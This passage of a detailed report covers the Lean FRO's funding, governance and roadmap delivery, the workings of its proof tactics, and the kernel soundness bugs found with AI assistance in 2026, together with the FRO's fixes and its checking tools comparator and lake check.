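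It would be harder for volunteers to take over the FRO's work. The FRO welcomes outside contributions to documentation, error messages and the standard library. But in its roadmap it said that some central work was unsuitable for outside contributors, including a new interpreter inside the kernel and a project to process parts of a file in parallel, because such work takes deep knowledge of Lean and a record of reliability. This is sensible for a program whose mistakes could validate false proofs, but it leaves few people outside the staff who could continue that work.

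### Who has paid, and how much

The table draws on the Lean FRO's launch statement, its first-year review and the timeline on its *About* page. The amounts and purposes of the later gifts come from Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* and Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*.

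| Date | Donor | Sum announced | Purpose announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Simons Foundation International, Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Richard Merkin | None | The five-year mission |
| By August 2024 | Founders Pledge | None | None |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | $5 million | Making Lean easier to use and linking formal with informal mathematics |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko, to the Mathlib Initiative | $5 million | Expanding Mathlib |
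| February 2026 | Harmonic, an AI company | $300,000 | Formal reasoning and mathematical AI |
| July 2026 | Amazon | None | Long-term support, to make proof accessible to every developer |

Gerko's gift, often quoted as $10 million, was split evenly between the FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which is hosted by another nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy. Gerko's company, XTX Markets, also provided the first money for Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund, which pays for outside projects. De Moura put the fund's 2025 grants at $18 million and counted 14 projects that feature Lean. The fund's money is not income for the FRO, whose timeline to early September 2026 lists no gift from XTX Markets itself.

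Amazon's executives called their support "substantial" but named no sum. Both they and the Lean FRO say it is the FRO's largest single donation. If that is true, and they count Gerko's $5 million as one gift, Amazon gave or pledged more than $5 million. A pledge spread over several years could still be less than $5 million a year.

The announced sums for the FRO itself total $5.3 million, which cannot have paid for three years of work by a team of this size. The FRO did not give a budget in its first-year review, but Gerko's gift allows a rough estimate. If $5 million pays for five engineers for three years, each costs about $330,000 a year, including equipment and administration. At that rate, 19 people would cost about $6.3 million a year, near the lower end of the $5–15 million that Rodriques and Marblestone had proposed, and Harmonic's gift would pay for about two and a half weeks of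 the team's work. The founding donors probably paid for most of the core team.

Among the later donors, only Amazon named verified software and the safety of AI agents as its main reason for giving. Gerko's money pays for document tools, a browser workbench and editor improvements, all of which help mathematicians first. Harmonic's gift is for mathematical AI.

### What happens in August 2028

In December 2025 de Moura said that the FRO "must reach self-sustainability in August 2028 and become the Lean Foundation". The Lean FRO has had this plan since it was founded. In its first two yearly roadmaps, it named the Rust and Linux Foundations as its models and promised to develop strategies for long-term funding. Both foundations are nonprofits that collect membership fees from companies whose products use the software.

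In August 2024 the Lean FRO wrote that donors had given enough to put Lean on "a strong path towards self-sufficiency". Its roadmap for the year from August 2025 and its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 do not mention self-sustainability or a Lean Foundation. Both are mostly lists of engineering tasks, and the FRO still mentions self-sustainability on its *About* page, so it has probably not dropped the aim. But less than two years before the deadline, it has not explained in any of these documents who would join the foundation, what members would pay or how they would choose its directors.

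The FRO also does not define "self-sustaining". The term could mean funded by membership fees, income from services or donors who give every year. In its latest plan, the FRO mentions "customers" who want tools for AI agents and promises to turn one such tool into a product, but does not say whether these customers pay.

To copy the Rust Foundation, the Lean FRO would have to change more than its name. Nichols (2026), in *2025 Rust Foundation Annual Report Project Director Update*, describes a yearly report on the foundation's finances and a strategy for 2026–2028. The foundation's staff prepared the strategy with the Rust project's leaders and surveyed the whole project. The foundation supports the project, but the two have separate leaders. Lean has no such division because the FRO's employees do most of the development, according to the Lean FRO's *People*.

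A Lean Foundation could keep those employees, which would require roughly $6 million a year indefinitely. It could instead ask companies to employ Lean's developers. That would cost the foundation much less, but each company would decide what its developers worked on.

The FRO could stay open even if no foundation is ready in time. The 2020 proposal allowed renewal only in exceptional cases, but Rodriques later told FAS that five years is a useful guideline for funders and that it is fine for a mission to take seven. Marblestone said in the same interview that a few FROs have already become independent nonprofits. If the FRO misses its deadline, it will most likely get more time under Convergent Research, provided that donors agree to pay for it.

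Lean would survive in any case because its code is open, but the paid work, which included twelve releases in 2025, could stop. De Moura intends 2026 to be the last year of large changes to the language and its standard library, and a stable language should need fewer engineers. However, AI is adding to the amount of code that someone has to keep working whenever Lean changes. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the startup Axiom used AI agents to translate one reference work into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mathlib, which people built over eight years, had about 2 million lines in December 2025.

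### Amazon as employer, user and donor

In November 2023, before Amazon's gift, the Lean FRO (2023) reported that Lean had become a strategic open-source project at the company. AWS now uses Lean to verify the policy language that keeps its customers' AI agents within set limits. It also uses Lean for privacy protections and for its AI chip compiler, and one of its scientists used a language model with Lean to prove the Aurora database's repair protocol correct. If the published list of directors is current, de Moura, who works for Amazon, has one of three votes on the FRO's board.

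Computer Weekly asked de Moura and Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning at AWS, why Lean should not be an Amazon project. De Moura answered that Lean's strength comes from contributors in mathematics, computer science and physics, and that an independent nonprofit keeps this community growing. Cook said that open development lets users and auditors inspect the tools, and that every outside contribution makes Amazon's next verification project easier. Both men work for Amazon, but Cook's answer is credible because it explains how Amazon benefits. If mathematicians and rival companies stopped contributing, Amazon would have to pay for work it now gets for free.

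Amazon could misuse its position by trying to make Lean accept a proof that its products need, or by drawing the engineers towards its own priorities. The independent kernels, for which de Moura's slogan is "Don't trust us. Verify.", make the first very difficult. But they don't protect against the second, which could lead the FRO to spend a year on the wrong features.

The published plans do not clearly favor Amazon. In August 2024, two years before the gift, the Lean FRO promised to support companies' private build systems, naming Google's and Amazon's as examples. It also promised help for Mathlib and for a project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In its first plan after the gift, the FRO describes a tool for AI agents as strategically important, which suits Amazon but would suit Harmonic and Axiom just as well. The FRO's three AI projects in that plan are all about mathematics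 or computer algebra. Plans like these would reveal only a blatant bias, though, because mathematicians and companies want many of the same improvements.

Users sometimes object to the FRO's priorities for reasons unrelated to its donors. When the FRO published its third roadmap, Eric Rodriguez complained in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that it again left out a debugger, a tool for finding errors in running programs. Chris Henson asked the FRO not to forget people who use an editor other than the one in the plan. Neither mentioned Amazon. A year later the Lean FRO acknowledged that users kept asking for a debugger but decided against one because AI agents were getting good at finding bugs. That may be the right decision, but it shows that the staff can overrule a repeated request from users, who have no formal vote in the published structure.

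De Moura's job at Amazon helps the FRO because he sees what a large company needs from a proof assistant. If he really does the FRO work in his spare time, Amazon also pays most of the cost of employing him. But Amazon has first claim on his time. The FRO has reduced this risk by building up a staff that does not work for Amazon. Lean had no such independent staff when de Moura left Microsoft.

The remaining conflict of interest is ordinary, and ordinary measures would help. The FRO does not explain in its *About* page or latest roadmap what conditions came with Amazon's gift, or whether de Moura abstains when the board discusses Amazon. The board has three members, so his abstention would leave Marblestone and Avigad to decide. If the FRO published the gift's size and conditions and a rule on abstention, outsiders could judge the arrangement without relying on the good faith of the people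 involved.

### AI companies that depend on Lean

Amazon is unusual among Lean's corporate users mainly because it has paid a large sum. Harmonic calls Lean the "backbone" of its mission, since Harmonic's model Aristotle uses Lean to check its answers. The FRO listed support for Harmonic among its first-year results about 18 months before Harmonic's gift. Axiom has raised $200 million in a single round, forty times what Gerko gave the FRO.

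These companies have a motive to keep Lean healthy, but each benefits whether or not it pays. Rodriques and Marblestone described this problem in 2020, and it returns once an FRO needs permanent funding from industry. Amazon's gift suggests that one very large user may find it worthwhile to pay even if others do not. Convergent Research also lists the OpenAI Foundation and the Beneficial AI Foundation among its funders, but does not say which of its FROs they support.

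The companies could also weaken the FRO unintentionally by hiring away Lean's developers, since any well-funded startup can offer them more money. Axiom's $200 million would fund the whole team for about thirty years at the rate estimated above. Losing even three or four of the people who understand the central components would hurt the FRO, because it says newcomers cannot easily do their work.

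A foundation with many corporate members would make the FRO less dependent on any one of them, and rival members would have reason to watch each other's influence. There are enough potential members, since in January 2026 de Moura listed AWS, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among Lean's industrial users. By early September, Amazon was the only one of the five whose support appeared in the FRO's timeline.

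## What the Lean FRO promised and what it delivered

The Lean FRO publishes roadmaps, and about once a month it releases a new version of Lean with notes on what changed. Anyone considering funding the FRO after August 2028 can compare the roadmaps with the releases.

The Lean FRO's first roadmap is difficult to check because it lists more than twenty deliverables for the next five years but gives a starting year for only a few. The second and third roadmaps have deadlines of July 2025 and July 2026, and the current one runs to February 2027. The table compares the main promises in these three roadmaps with what the FRO had released by mid-September 2026.

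| Promise | Due | State in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `bv_decide`, automatic proofs about bits | July 2025 | Delivered by July 2025 |
| `grind`, general proof automation | July 2025 | Delivered in August 2025 |
| New compiler, if time allowed | July 2025 | Delivered in August 2025 |
| Reference manual | July 2025 | In use by August 2025 and still growing |
| Module system | July 2025 | Delivered by January 2026 |
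| Chat assistant in the editor | July 2025 | No evidence of delivery |
| Version ranges for packages | July 2026 | Delivered in December 2025 |
| New `do` notation | July 2026 | Partly delivered in July 2026 |
| First version of a browser workbench | July 2026 | In beta testing |
| Release candidate of standard library 1.0 | July 2026 | No evidence of delivery; work continues |
| Code formatter | July 2026 | No evidence of delivery; now due by February 2027 |
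| First version of a counterexample generator | July 2026 | No evidence of delivery; missing from the current roadmap |
| Case studies | July 2026 | No evidence of delivery; missing from the current roadmap |
| Stack allocation in the compiler | July 2026 | Postponed; programming starts in early 2027 |
| `lean-beam`, a finished tool for AI agents | February 2027 | Preview available |

### Second-year work that arrived, mostly late

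The FRO delivered most of the language work it had promised for July 2025, some of it weeks or months late. In a post on 15 August, the Lean FRO (2025) announced `grind` and the new compiler as the "culmination of our Year 2 roadmap".

The Lean FRO had promised a new compiler only "bandwidth-permitting", so the compiler is a better result than its delivery date suggests. De Moura says work on it began in late 2022, then stopped until 2025. The old compiler was written in C++. The new one is written in Lean, which leaves only the kernel and the runtime (the code that supports a Lean program while it runs) in C and C++. De Moura says the change fixed long-standing bugs and makes optimizations easier to write.

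The module system, which took longer, lets programmers keep parts of a file private, so that changing those parts doesn't force Lean to reprocess every file that depends on it. The FRO laid the groundwork in June 2025, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.20.0* (2025), and in January 2026 de Moura listed the finished system among the previous year's releases. He reported that the memory needed to open all of Mathlib had fallen from 6 GB to 3 GB. That month he also listed the module system among the parts of Lean that still needed improvement.

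The reference manual has a similar history. The Lean FRO called it "essential yet currently missing" in 2023 and conceded a year later that it was unfinished. By January 2026 de Moura described its coverage as comprehensive, with a new chapter on how to validate Lean proofs. In *Discussion* (Rothgang, 2025), a thread about the third roadmap on the Lean community's chat server, Ching-Tsun Chou had written that the manual was very hard to understand without many examples.

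The chat assistant for the editor appears to have been dropped. De Moura did not mention it in his review of 2025, and it is missing from the later roadmaps. The FRO has not given a reason, but better general models may have made the assistant unnecessary. In *A Decade of Lean* (de Moura, 2025), a talk from the month the assistant was due, he called Claude 4 "fantastic on Lean code".

### Third-year promises that slipped

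The third roadmap was less successful. The Lean FRO promised a release candidate (a version that becomes final unless testers find a serious fault) of version 1.0 of the standard library by July 2026, with every fundamental module "fully specified and verified". In its current roadmap, the Lean FRO says it still has to remove "long-standing issues" from basic parts of the library, and it aims to bring those parts only "close to stabilization" by February 2027.

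This delay affects anyone who wants their proofs to keep working. The standard library contains the lists, numbers and tables that nearly every Lean program uses, along with proved facts about them. If the FRO renames one of those facts, proofs that cite it eventually stop working. In September 2026 it renamed several common facts about if-then-else expressions, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). The old names still work but now trigger a warning. De Moura said in January that the library would be "completed" in 2026, but the current roadmap makes that unlikely.

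The code formatter has been on the FRO's list for longer, since its first roadmap. It would lay out everyone's code in the same style, which is convenient in large shared projects. In August 2025, Marc Huisinga told users in the chat thread that it would "hopefully be fully functional by the end of year 3". The FRO now promises to ship it by February 2027.

The `do` notation came closest to its deadline. It lets Lean programmers write a sequence of steps, with loops and variables that change, much as they would in Python. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026) lists the new version among the features of the June release, and the FRO made it the default on 13 July, according to the Reference's *Lean 4.32.0* (2026).

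The FRO had promised two additions to the notation. One was support for proofs about programs. Its syntax was still experimental in September, and Lean displays a warning when anyone uses it. The other was async/await, which lets programs do other work while they wait for something such as a network reply. It does not appear in the highlights of the July, August and September releases or in the current roadmap, although the FRO plans to "complete" the notation.

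The FRO also delayed the second stage of the compiler. It had promised stack allocation, which makes programs faster by keeping short-lived data in memory that the program can release quickly. It now plans to spend the rest of 2026 on the design and start programming at the beginning of 2027. It says these are deep changes and "rushing them would be a mistake". The delay is reasonable, since a compiler error can make a program that has been proved correct misbehave.

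Two promises disappeared without explanation. One was the counterexample generator, a tool that looks for a case in which a statement is false, so that nobody spends days trying to prove it. For example, someone might claim that a sorting function always returns a permutation of its input, when the function actually drops duplicates. The generator could produce the list 3, 3, 1 as a counterexample. Such a tool would be especially useful for specifications and code written by AI, because it can expose a mistake before anyone attempts a proof.

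Kim Morrison of the FRO wrote in August 2025 that a complete rebuild of Plausible, an existing tool that tests statements on random inputs, might provide most of the generator, but told readers to take this "with a grain of salt". De Moura still listed the generator among the goals for 2026. It is absent from the FRO's current roadmap and from the highlights of the three latest releases.

The Lean FRO's other promise was a set of case studies in software and hardware verification. It planned to publish each as a public code repository with a detailed account of the method and difficulties, as "concrete evidence of Lean's readiness for serious applied work". Joachim Breitner said in the chat thread that the FRO had specific projects in mind. The FRO's timeline, which runs to September 2026, lists verification projects by Microsoft and Amazon but no case study by the FRO. Companies publish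 such work, but they have less reason than the FRO to describe projects that went badly.

The FRO delivered some of its third-year work. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.26.0* (2025), users can now specify a range of versions for a package, and Lean's build tool selects the newest one in that range. Verso, the FRO's authoring software, now produces PDFs, and people outside the FRO are testing the browser workbench.

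### Six-month plans and the decision against a debugger

The FRO adopted six-month roadmaps in September 2026 because its field changes quickly. These should be more accurate than yearly ones, but they also make it easier for unfinished work to drop out between plans, as the generator and the case studies did. The FRO could prevent this by starting each roadmap with a list of the previous one's unfinished items and what it plans to do with each.

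The FRO did explain why it decided against building a debugger. In 2023 it planned to start on one in its second or third year and said the work depended on improvements to the code generator, the part of the compiler that produces the final program. The new code generator arrived in 2025, but the FRO now argues that a debugger "matters less every month" because of AI agents, and that building one would take scarce time from the compiler engineers.

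The second reason is stronger, given how much compiler work the FRO has already postponed. The first is a forecast, and the FRO cites no measurements for it. If agents are worse at debugging Lean programs than the FRO expects, it can reconsider in six months.

### bv_decide: from bits to a checked certificate

Processors store a number as a fixed-length row of zeros and ones, called a bit-vector. Cryptographic code, compression software and hardware designs manipulate these bits directly, and writing proofs about them by hand is tedious. The tactic `bv_decide` finds such proofs automatically. The FRO had promised it in the second roadmap under the name LeanSAT.

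Take the claim that (x AND y) OR x = x. AND gives 1 if both bits are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. To keep the example short, let x and y be single bits. Lean would probably prove something this easy by simplification alone, but harder goals go through the following steps:

1. **Goal.** The tactic assumes the opposite of the claim, that for some x and y the two sides differ. If this is impossible, the claim is true.
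2. **Circuit.** It turns the formula into logic gates that each work on single bits. Here, c is the output of x AND y, and d is the output of c OR x. The claim fails if d differs from x. For longer numbers, the circuit has such gates for every bit position.
3. **SAT problem.** It rewrites the circuit as a list of short conditions, called clauses, that must all be true together. A SAT solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy such a list.
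4. **Certificate.** It runs a SAT solver called CaDiCaL. If no values work, the solver returns a certificate, a list of steps that lead from the clauses to a contradiction.
5. **Check.** A checker goes through the certificate step by step. If every step is valid, Lean accepts the original claim.

In the example, five clauses are enough for a contradiction:

| Number | Clause | Where it comes from |
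|---|---|---|
| 1 | d is 1 or x is 0 | If x is 1, then c OR x is 1 |
| 2 | d is 0 or x is 0 | The two sides differ, so d and x are not both 1 |
| 3 | d is 1 or x is 1 | The two sides differ, so d and x are not both 0 |
| 4 | d is 0, or c is 1, or x is 1 | If d is 1, then c or x must be 1 |
| 5 | c is 0 or x is 1 | If x AND y is 1, then x is 1 |

The certificate needs only two steps. First, x must be 0, because if it were 1, clause 1 would require d to be 1 and clause 2 would require d to be 0. Second, if x is 0, then clause 3 makes d 1, clause 4 makes c 1, and clause 5 makes x 1, which contradicts x being 0. The certificate lists the clauses used in each step, so the checker never has to search.

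Josh Clune wrote the checker during an internship at Amazon Web Services, and Henrik Böving of the FRO developed most of the rest. The checker is a Lean program with a proof that if it accepts a certificate, the clauses have no solution. A bug in CaDiCaL can therefore make `bv_decide` fail but cannot make Lean accept a false claim.

This protection reduces performance somewhat. De Moura reported in January 2026 that `bv_decide` solves 96 per cent of the bit-vector problems in SMT-LIB, a public collection of test problems for automatic solvers. The best solver, Bitwuzla, solves 99 per cent, so `bv_decide` fails on about four times as many problems. De Moura does not give the time limit for each problem. The September 2026 release made the first stage of `bv_decide` up to six times faster on some large problems, but he has not published a newer comparison.

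The method works only when every number has a fixed size. A theorem about lists of any length, such as the one about insertion sort, can't be translated into a finite circuit.

### grind: several solvers with shared notes

`grind` handles a wider range of goals. De Moura compares it to a virtual whiteboard where several solvers write facts and read one another's results. Like `bv_decide`, it assumes the goal is false and looks for a contradiction.

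Suppose a user wants to prove that b ≤ 5 and knows three things about the whole numbers a and b and a function f:

- a = b
- f(a) ≤ 4 or f(b) ≤ 5
- The library contains a lemma, an already proved fact, that x ≤ f(x) for every x.

`grind` first assumes the opposite of the goal, b > 5. It then groups equal terms. It puts a and b in one group because a = b, and f(a) and f(b) in another because a function gives equal results for equal inputs. Any fact `grind` then derives about one member of a group applies to the others.

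Next, `grind` looks for useful lemmas. Because the lemma about f applies to every number, it has endless instances, and `grind` uses only those that match a term it has already recorded. It has recorded f(a), so it adds a ≤ f(a). It doesn't need to add b ≤ f(b), because a and b are in the same group, and so are f(a) and f(b).

The "or" leaves two possibilities, and `grind` tries each. If f(a) ≤ 4, its arithmetic solver combines a ≤ f(a) with a = b to get b ≤ 4, which contradicts b > 5. If f(b) ≤ 5, the same steps give b ≤ 5, which also contradicts b > 5. Neither case is possible, so the goal is true.

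The choice of lemmas greatly affects speed. If every mention of one operation brings in everything known about another, the board fills with unneeded facts. Lean had this problem with the function that counts how often an element occurs in a list, because any mention of it also brought in the theory of filtering lists. In August 2026 the FRO changed the rule so that `grind` connects the two operations only when both are already on the board, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026).

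De Moura also says `grind` is bad at puzzles such as a large Sudoku or coloring a graph, because they can require thousands or millions of case splits. He recommends `bv_decide` for those.

Since September 2026, `grind` and `bv_decide` can work together. In an example from the release notes, g is an arbitrary function, d = a OR b, and the top two bits of g(d) are 0. The goal is to prove that the second-highest bit of g(a OR b) is 0. On its own, `bv_decide` treats g(d) and g(a OR b) as unrelated unknowns and returns a false counterexample. When the tactics are combined, `grind` has already identified the two terms as equal, so the SAT solver receives the right problem and the proof succeeds.

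The recent release notes also list `grind` bugs, including several that made it produce invalid proofs. In one case, `grind` treated two ways of writing the same number as different values and "proved" a contradiction. The kernel rejected the proof, so users saw an error message instead of a false theorem. The FRO can therefore change `grind` every month without putting existing theorems at risk.

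### mvcgen: from a program to verification conditions

`grind` and `bv_decide` prove formulas, so they can't be applied directly to a program with loops and changing variables. `mvcgen` takes such a program and a statement of what it should achieve. Like Dafny and Verus, it then produces verification conditions, which are formulas that `grind` and `bv_decide` can try to prove.

`mvcgen` does this using weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a step is the least that must be true before the step for the required property to be true after it. For example, if a variable `total` must be even after a step that adds 2x to it, then `total` + 2x must be even before the step. `mvcgen` has a rule like this for each kind of step and applies the rules until only formulas about numbers and data are left.

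A program without loops may need only one condition. In an example from the July 2026 release notes, a function adds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn to a number n, and the claim is that the result is n + 15. After the tool works through the five steps, an arithmetic tactic finishes the proof.

Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how often they will run. The programmer has to supply an invariant, which for a loop must hold before the first pass and after every pass. The September release notes give the example of a function that starts with a total of 0, goes through a list, and adds twice each number to the total. The function should return an even number, which the specification expresses as "the result is 2k for some whole number k". The invariant is that the total leaves no remainder when divided by 2. This leads to three conditions:

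- Before the first pass, 0 leaves no remainder when divided by 2.
- If the total leaves no remainder before a pass, it leaves none after 2x has been added.
- If the final total leaves no remainder, it is 2k for some k.

Lean proves the first two conditions automatically. The third requires a specific k, so the author adds one line giving half the total as k. A language model could write that line and the invariant, and a wrong invariant would leave a condition that nobody can prove.

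This example uses a newer version of `mvcgen`, which the FRO rewrote during its third year. The FRO renamed the new version `vcgen` in August 2026 and kept the original. It plans a major release of `vcgen` in Lean 4.35.0.

Dafny would produce much the same conditions for this loop, but in Lean the translation from program to conditions is itself a series of proof steps, which the kernel also checks. `vcgen` now also works on programs in other languages if someone defines in Lean how those programs behave, although the result is then only as reliable as the definition.

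### AI agents as users and authors

The FRO says AI-generated proofs are becoming a major use of `grind` and `bv_decide`. It therefore wants the tactics' documentation and error messages to work as well for agents as for people, and it wants the tactics to stop quickly and give the reason when they cannot prove a goal. An agent may attempt a proof hundreds of times, so a tactic that takes a minute to fail wastes much of the agent's time.

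`lean-beam` is the FRO's tool for connecting agents to Lean. Customers asked the FRO to include such a tool with Lean itself, and it plans to turn the current preview into a stable product by February 2027. The FRO still has to decide how `lean-beam` should work with saved progress. In July 2026 it added experimental options that save Lean's state to a file and reload it later, so that Lean doesn't have to repeat work on the unchanged part of a program. In its roadmap, the FRO doesn't report any test of whether agents prove more, or prove faster, with `lean-beam`.

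In July 2026, the FRO released Hex, a set of libraries for computer algebra, which is exact calculation with objects such as polynomials. Members of the FRO write the specifications, and AI agents write the code and the proofs. De Moura and Kleppmann recommend this division of work.

Algebra is a favorable subject for such a test. A specification for factoring a polynomial, for instance, can require that the factors multiply to the original and that none can be factored further. Few business programs have requirements as short and exact. The FRO says that Hex is "already competitive with the unverified state of the art", but the roadmap includes no benchmark for this, and a proof that the code is correct would not show how fast it runs.

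In Tau Ceti, also from July 2026, AI agents write Lean proofs that build on Mathlib. Mathematicians choose the targets, which include partial differential equations and several topics in algebra and geometry. Other AI systems review every contribution against published criteria before it can join the library.

The reviewers are necessary because the kernel would accept a correct proof about a badly chosen definition, and a later author might build on that definition for months. With AI reviewers, though, people no longer read every definition and theorem statement. The mathematicians still control the list of targets, which protects the goals more than the steps in between. The FRO could test the reviewers by submitting definitions with deliberate mistakes and counting how many pass review, but it doesn't report such a test in its roadmap.

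The FRO's third AI project, Palomar, is a public registry of results that Lean has checked.

### Usage figures

Lean has become more popular since the FRO began. In its first year, the FRO counted 49 per cent more monthly active users, 89 per cent more courses and 372 per cent more packages than a year earlier, though its review omits the underlying numbers. Later figures come from de Moura's January 2026 talk and the FRO's timeline.

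| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Installations of the Lean extension for the editor VS Code | More than 90,000 unique installations from the start of 2024 to January 2026 | How many people still use it |
| New code repositories | More than 900 in the last quarter of 2025, up 32 per cent on the previous quarter | Size, purpose and whether anyone maintains them |
| University courses | More than 50 by May 2025 | How many run each year, and how many students they have |
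| Stars on GitHub, where users mark projects they like | More than 5,000 in February 2025 and 7,500 in March 2026 | Any actual use |
| Uses of `grind` in Mathlib | More than 2,800 by January 2026 | Use in software verification |

The figure for `grind` is the most informative, because Mathlib's contributors didn't have to use the tactic but adopted it widely within five months. Installation counts are harder to interpret. According to the FRO's timeline, the VS Code extension passed 100,000 installations in September 2025. De Moura gave the lower figure four months later, probably because he counted only unique installations since 2024. Neither number includes people who use another editor or AI agents that don't need one.

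De Moura also points to the rankings of the analyst firm RedMonk, where Lean is the only proof assistant in what he calls a respectable position, near Nim and Smalltalk. RedMonk measures how much programmers use and discuss a language by counting projects on GitHub and activity on the question site Stack Overflow. Mathematicians who use Lean contribute to both counts.

None of these figures separates mathematics from software. A donor who cares about safer software would want to know how many programs in daily use have a Lean proof, how much of each program the proof covers, and whether the program's owners keep the proof up to date. The FRO does not publish this information. Its list of industrial users includes Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but a company can be listed for training models to solve mathematics problems.

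The FRO has better evidence that Lean has become faster. De Moura lists six releases that reduced the number of processor instructions needed to build Mathlib. If each reduction is measured against the previous release, the total fell by about a fifth. The largest reduction, 8.1 per cent, came from Jovan Gerbscheid, a contributor outside the FRO.

There is no comparable evidence about the effort of writing proofs. In 2023 the FRO planned to track an "overhead factor", the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary prose. The factor was often above 20, and the FRO wanted to reduce it to 5 or less. A year later it reported that nobody could calculate the factor reliably and that it was looking for a replacement. It does not name one in its later roadmaps. Length may matter less now that agents write many of the proofs, but running the agents still costs money. The FRO could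 run the same agent on a fixed set of programs with each new version of Lean and publish what the proofs cost.

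## Bugs in the Lean proof checker and the response to them

A faulty tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem as long as the kernel works. In July 2026, people working with AI models found two soundness bugs in the kernel itself. Each let the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. The FRO fixed both bugs by the end of the month and six more in August.

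### Two bugs within a week

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the FRO released a fix on 22 July. The kernel is supposed to reject any definition containing a variable that nothing has introduced. It did this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

According to the Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the gap. A metaprogram is a Lean program that runs while Lean processes a file and can build definitions and proofs, as tactics do. A malicious one already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the FRO concluded that the bug added no new danger. The bug did not affect people who check untrusted proofs with comparator.

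The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 3, for example, gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. According to the LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, the stunt was part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that he co-wrote.

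On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. The FRO pushed a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day, three days after the disproof became public.

The error was in how the kernel handles nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data that a programmer defines by listing the ways to build it. A list, for example, is either empty or an element followed by another list. A type is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as in a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one and checks the result. The conversion dropped parameters that the definition never used, so the kernel never checked what someone had supplied for them. The FRO says that this was a programming mistake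 and that Lean's underlying logic is sound, in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

People who write their own proofs in the usual way were not at risk, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source code makes the missing check itself. The bug endangered anyone who accepts proofs from strangers or AI systems. Comparator exists for these users, but the Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warned that the bug worked against comparator too. The FRO was one of these users, having launched a public leaderboard of hard problems in June. According to its *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, comparator verifies the submitted solutions automatically.

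Kumar's proof also passed a week-old copy of a second checker, nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but the old copy had a different one, which made it wrongly accept an expression in the part of the proof that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

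### Comparator, the Kernel Arena and `lake check`

Lean can export a finished proof to a file that other kernels can read. A checker can then examine the proof without running the metaprograms that produced it, which is why a bug like Hulin's does not threaten comparator. A comparator user supplies a challenge, which states the theorem, and a solution, which contains the proof. De Moura describes four steps:

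1. Comparator builds the challenge and the solution in sandboxes, where code in the solution cannot alter trusted files.
2. It exports both in the format that kernels read.
3. It checks that the solution proves exactly the declarations in the challenge.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms the user has permitted.

The third step catches a reworded theorem, and the fourth catches a placeholder such as `sorry`. Neither can catch a kernel error, so comparator also depends on a correct kernel. It can run nanoda in addition to Lean's own kernel. After the Collatz episode, the FRO urged users who deal with malicious proofs to update both kernels.

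To encourage people to write more kernels, the FRO opened the Lean Kernel Arena in April 2026. This public site tests whether each competing kernel accepts all of Mathlib and rejects a collection of false proofs and awkward special cases. It ranks kernels by how many tests of each kind they pass, their speed, their lines of code, and the days since someone last found them accepting something false. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, the results page of one entrant, also gives its time and memory use for each test, with the smallest tests taking less than a millisecond.

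De Moura wants university courses on programming languages to make writing a Lean kernel a standard exercise. That would produce many kernels, but a student's kernel is a useful check only if someone maintains it. The Arena is better at preventing old bugs from returning than at finding new ones, because people usually add a test for a bug after someone has discovered it.

Few users run a second kernel at present. The Lean FRO wants this to become routine and plans three commands for release by February 2027:

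- `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel, including some of comparator's checks.
- `lake check` followed by the name of another kernel, such as nanoda, does the same with that kernel.
- `lake check --paranoid` uses every kernel shipped with Lean, including new ones that other developers are writing.

The FRO will also include comparator in the standard download, and it plans a mode in which an ordinary build skips the official kernel. Users would then have to run `lake check` before they could call a proof verified. The commands should also make the outdated copies that Kumar's proof exposed less of a problem, as long as the FRO ships each kernel's fixes promptly.

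### More bugs in August

After the Collatz episode, the FRO reviewed the kernel and made a dozen changes for its August release. According to the Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), these included fixes for three soundness bugs in addition to the two from July. One of the three affected comparator users, unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

Eleven days later, the FRO fixed three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after using the company's internal models to attack the kernel. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) also records which other kernels would have caught them. The table shows these three bugs and the two from July.

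| Fixed | Found by | Error | What still worked |
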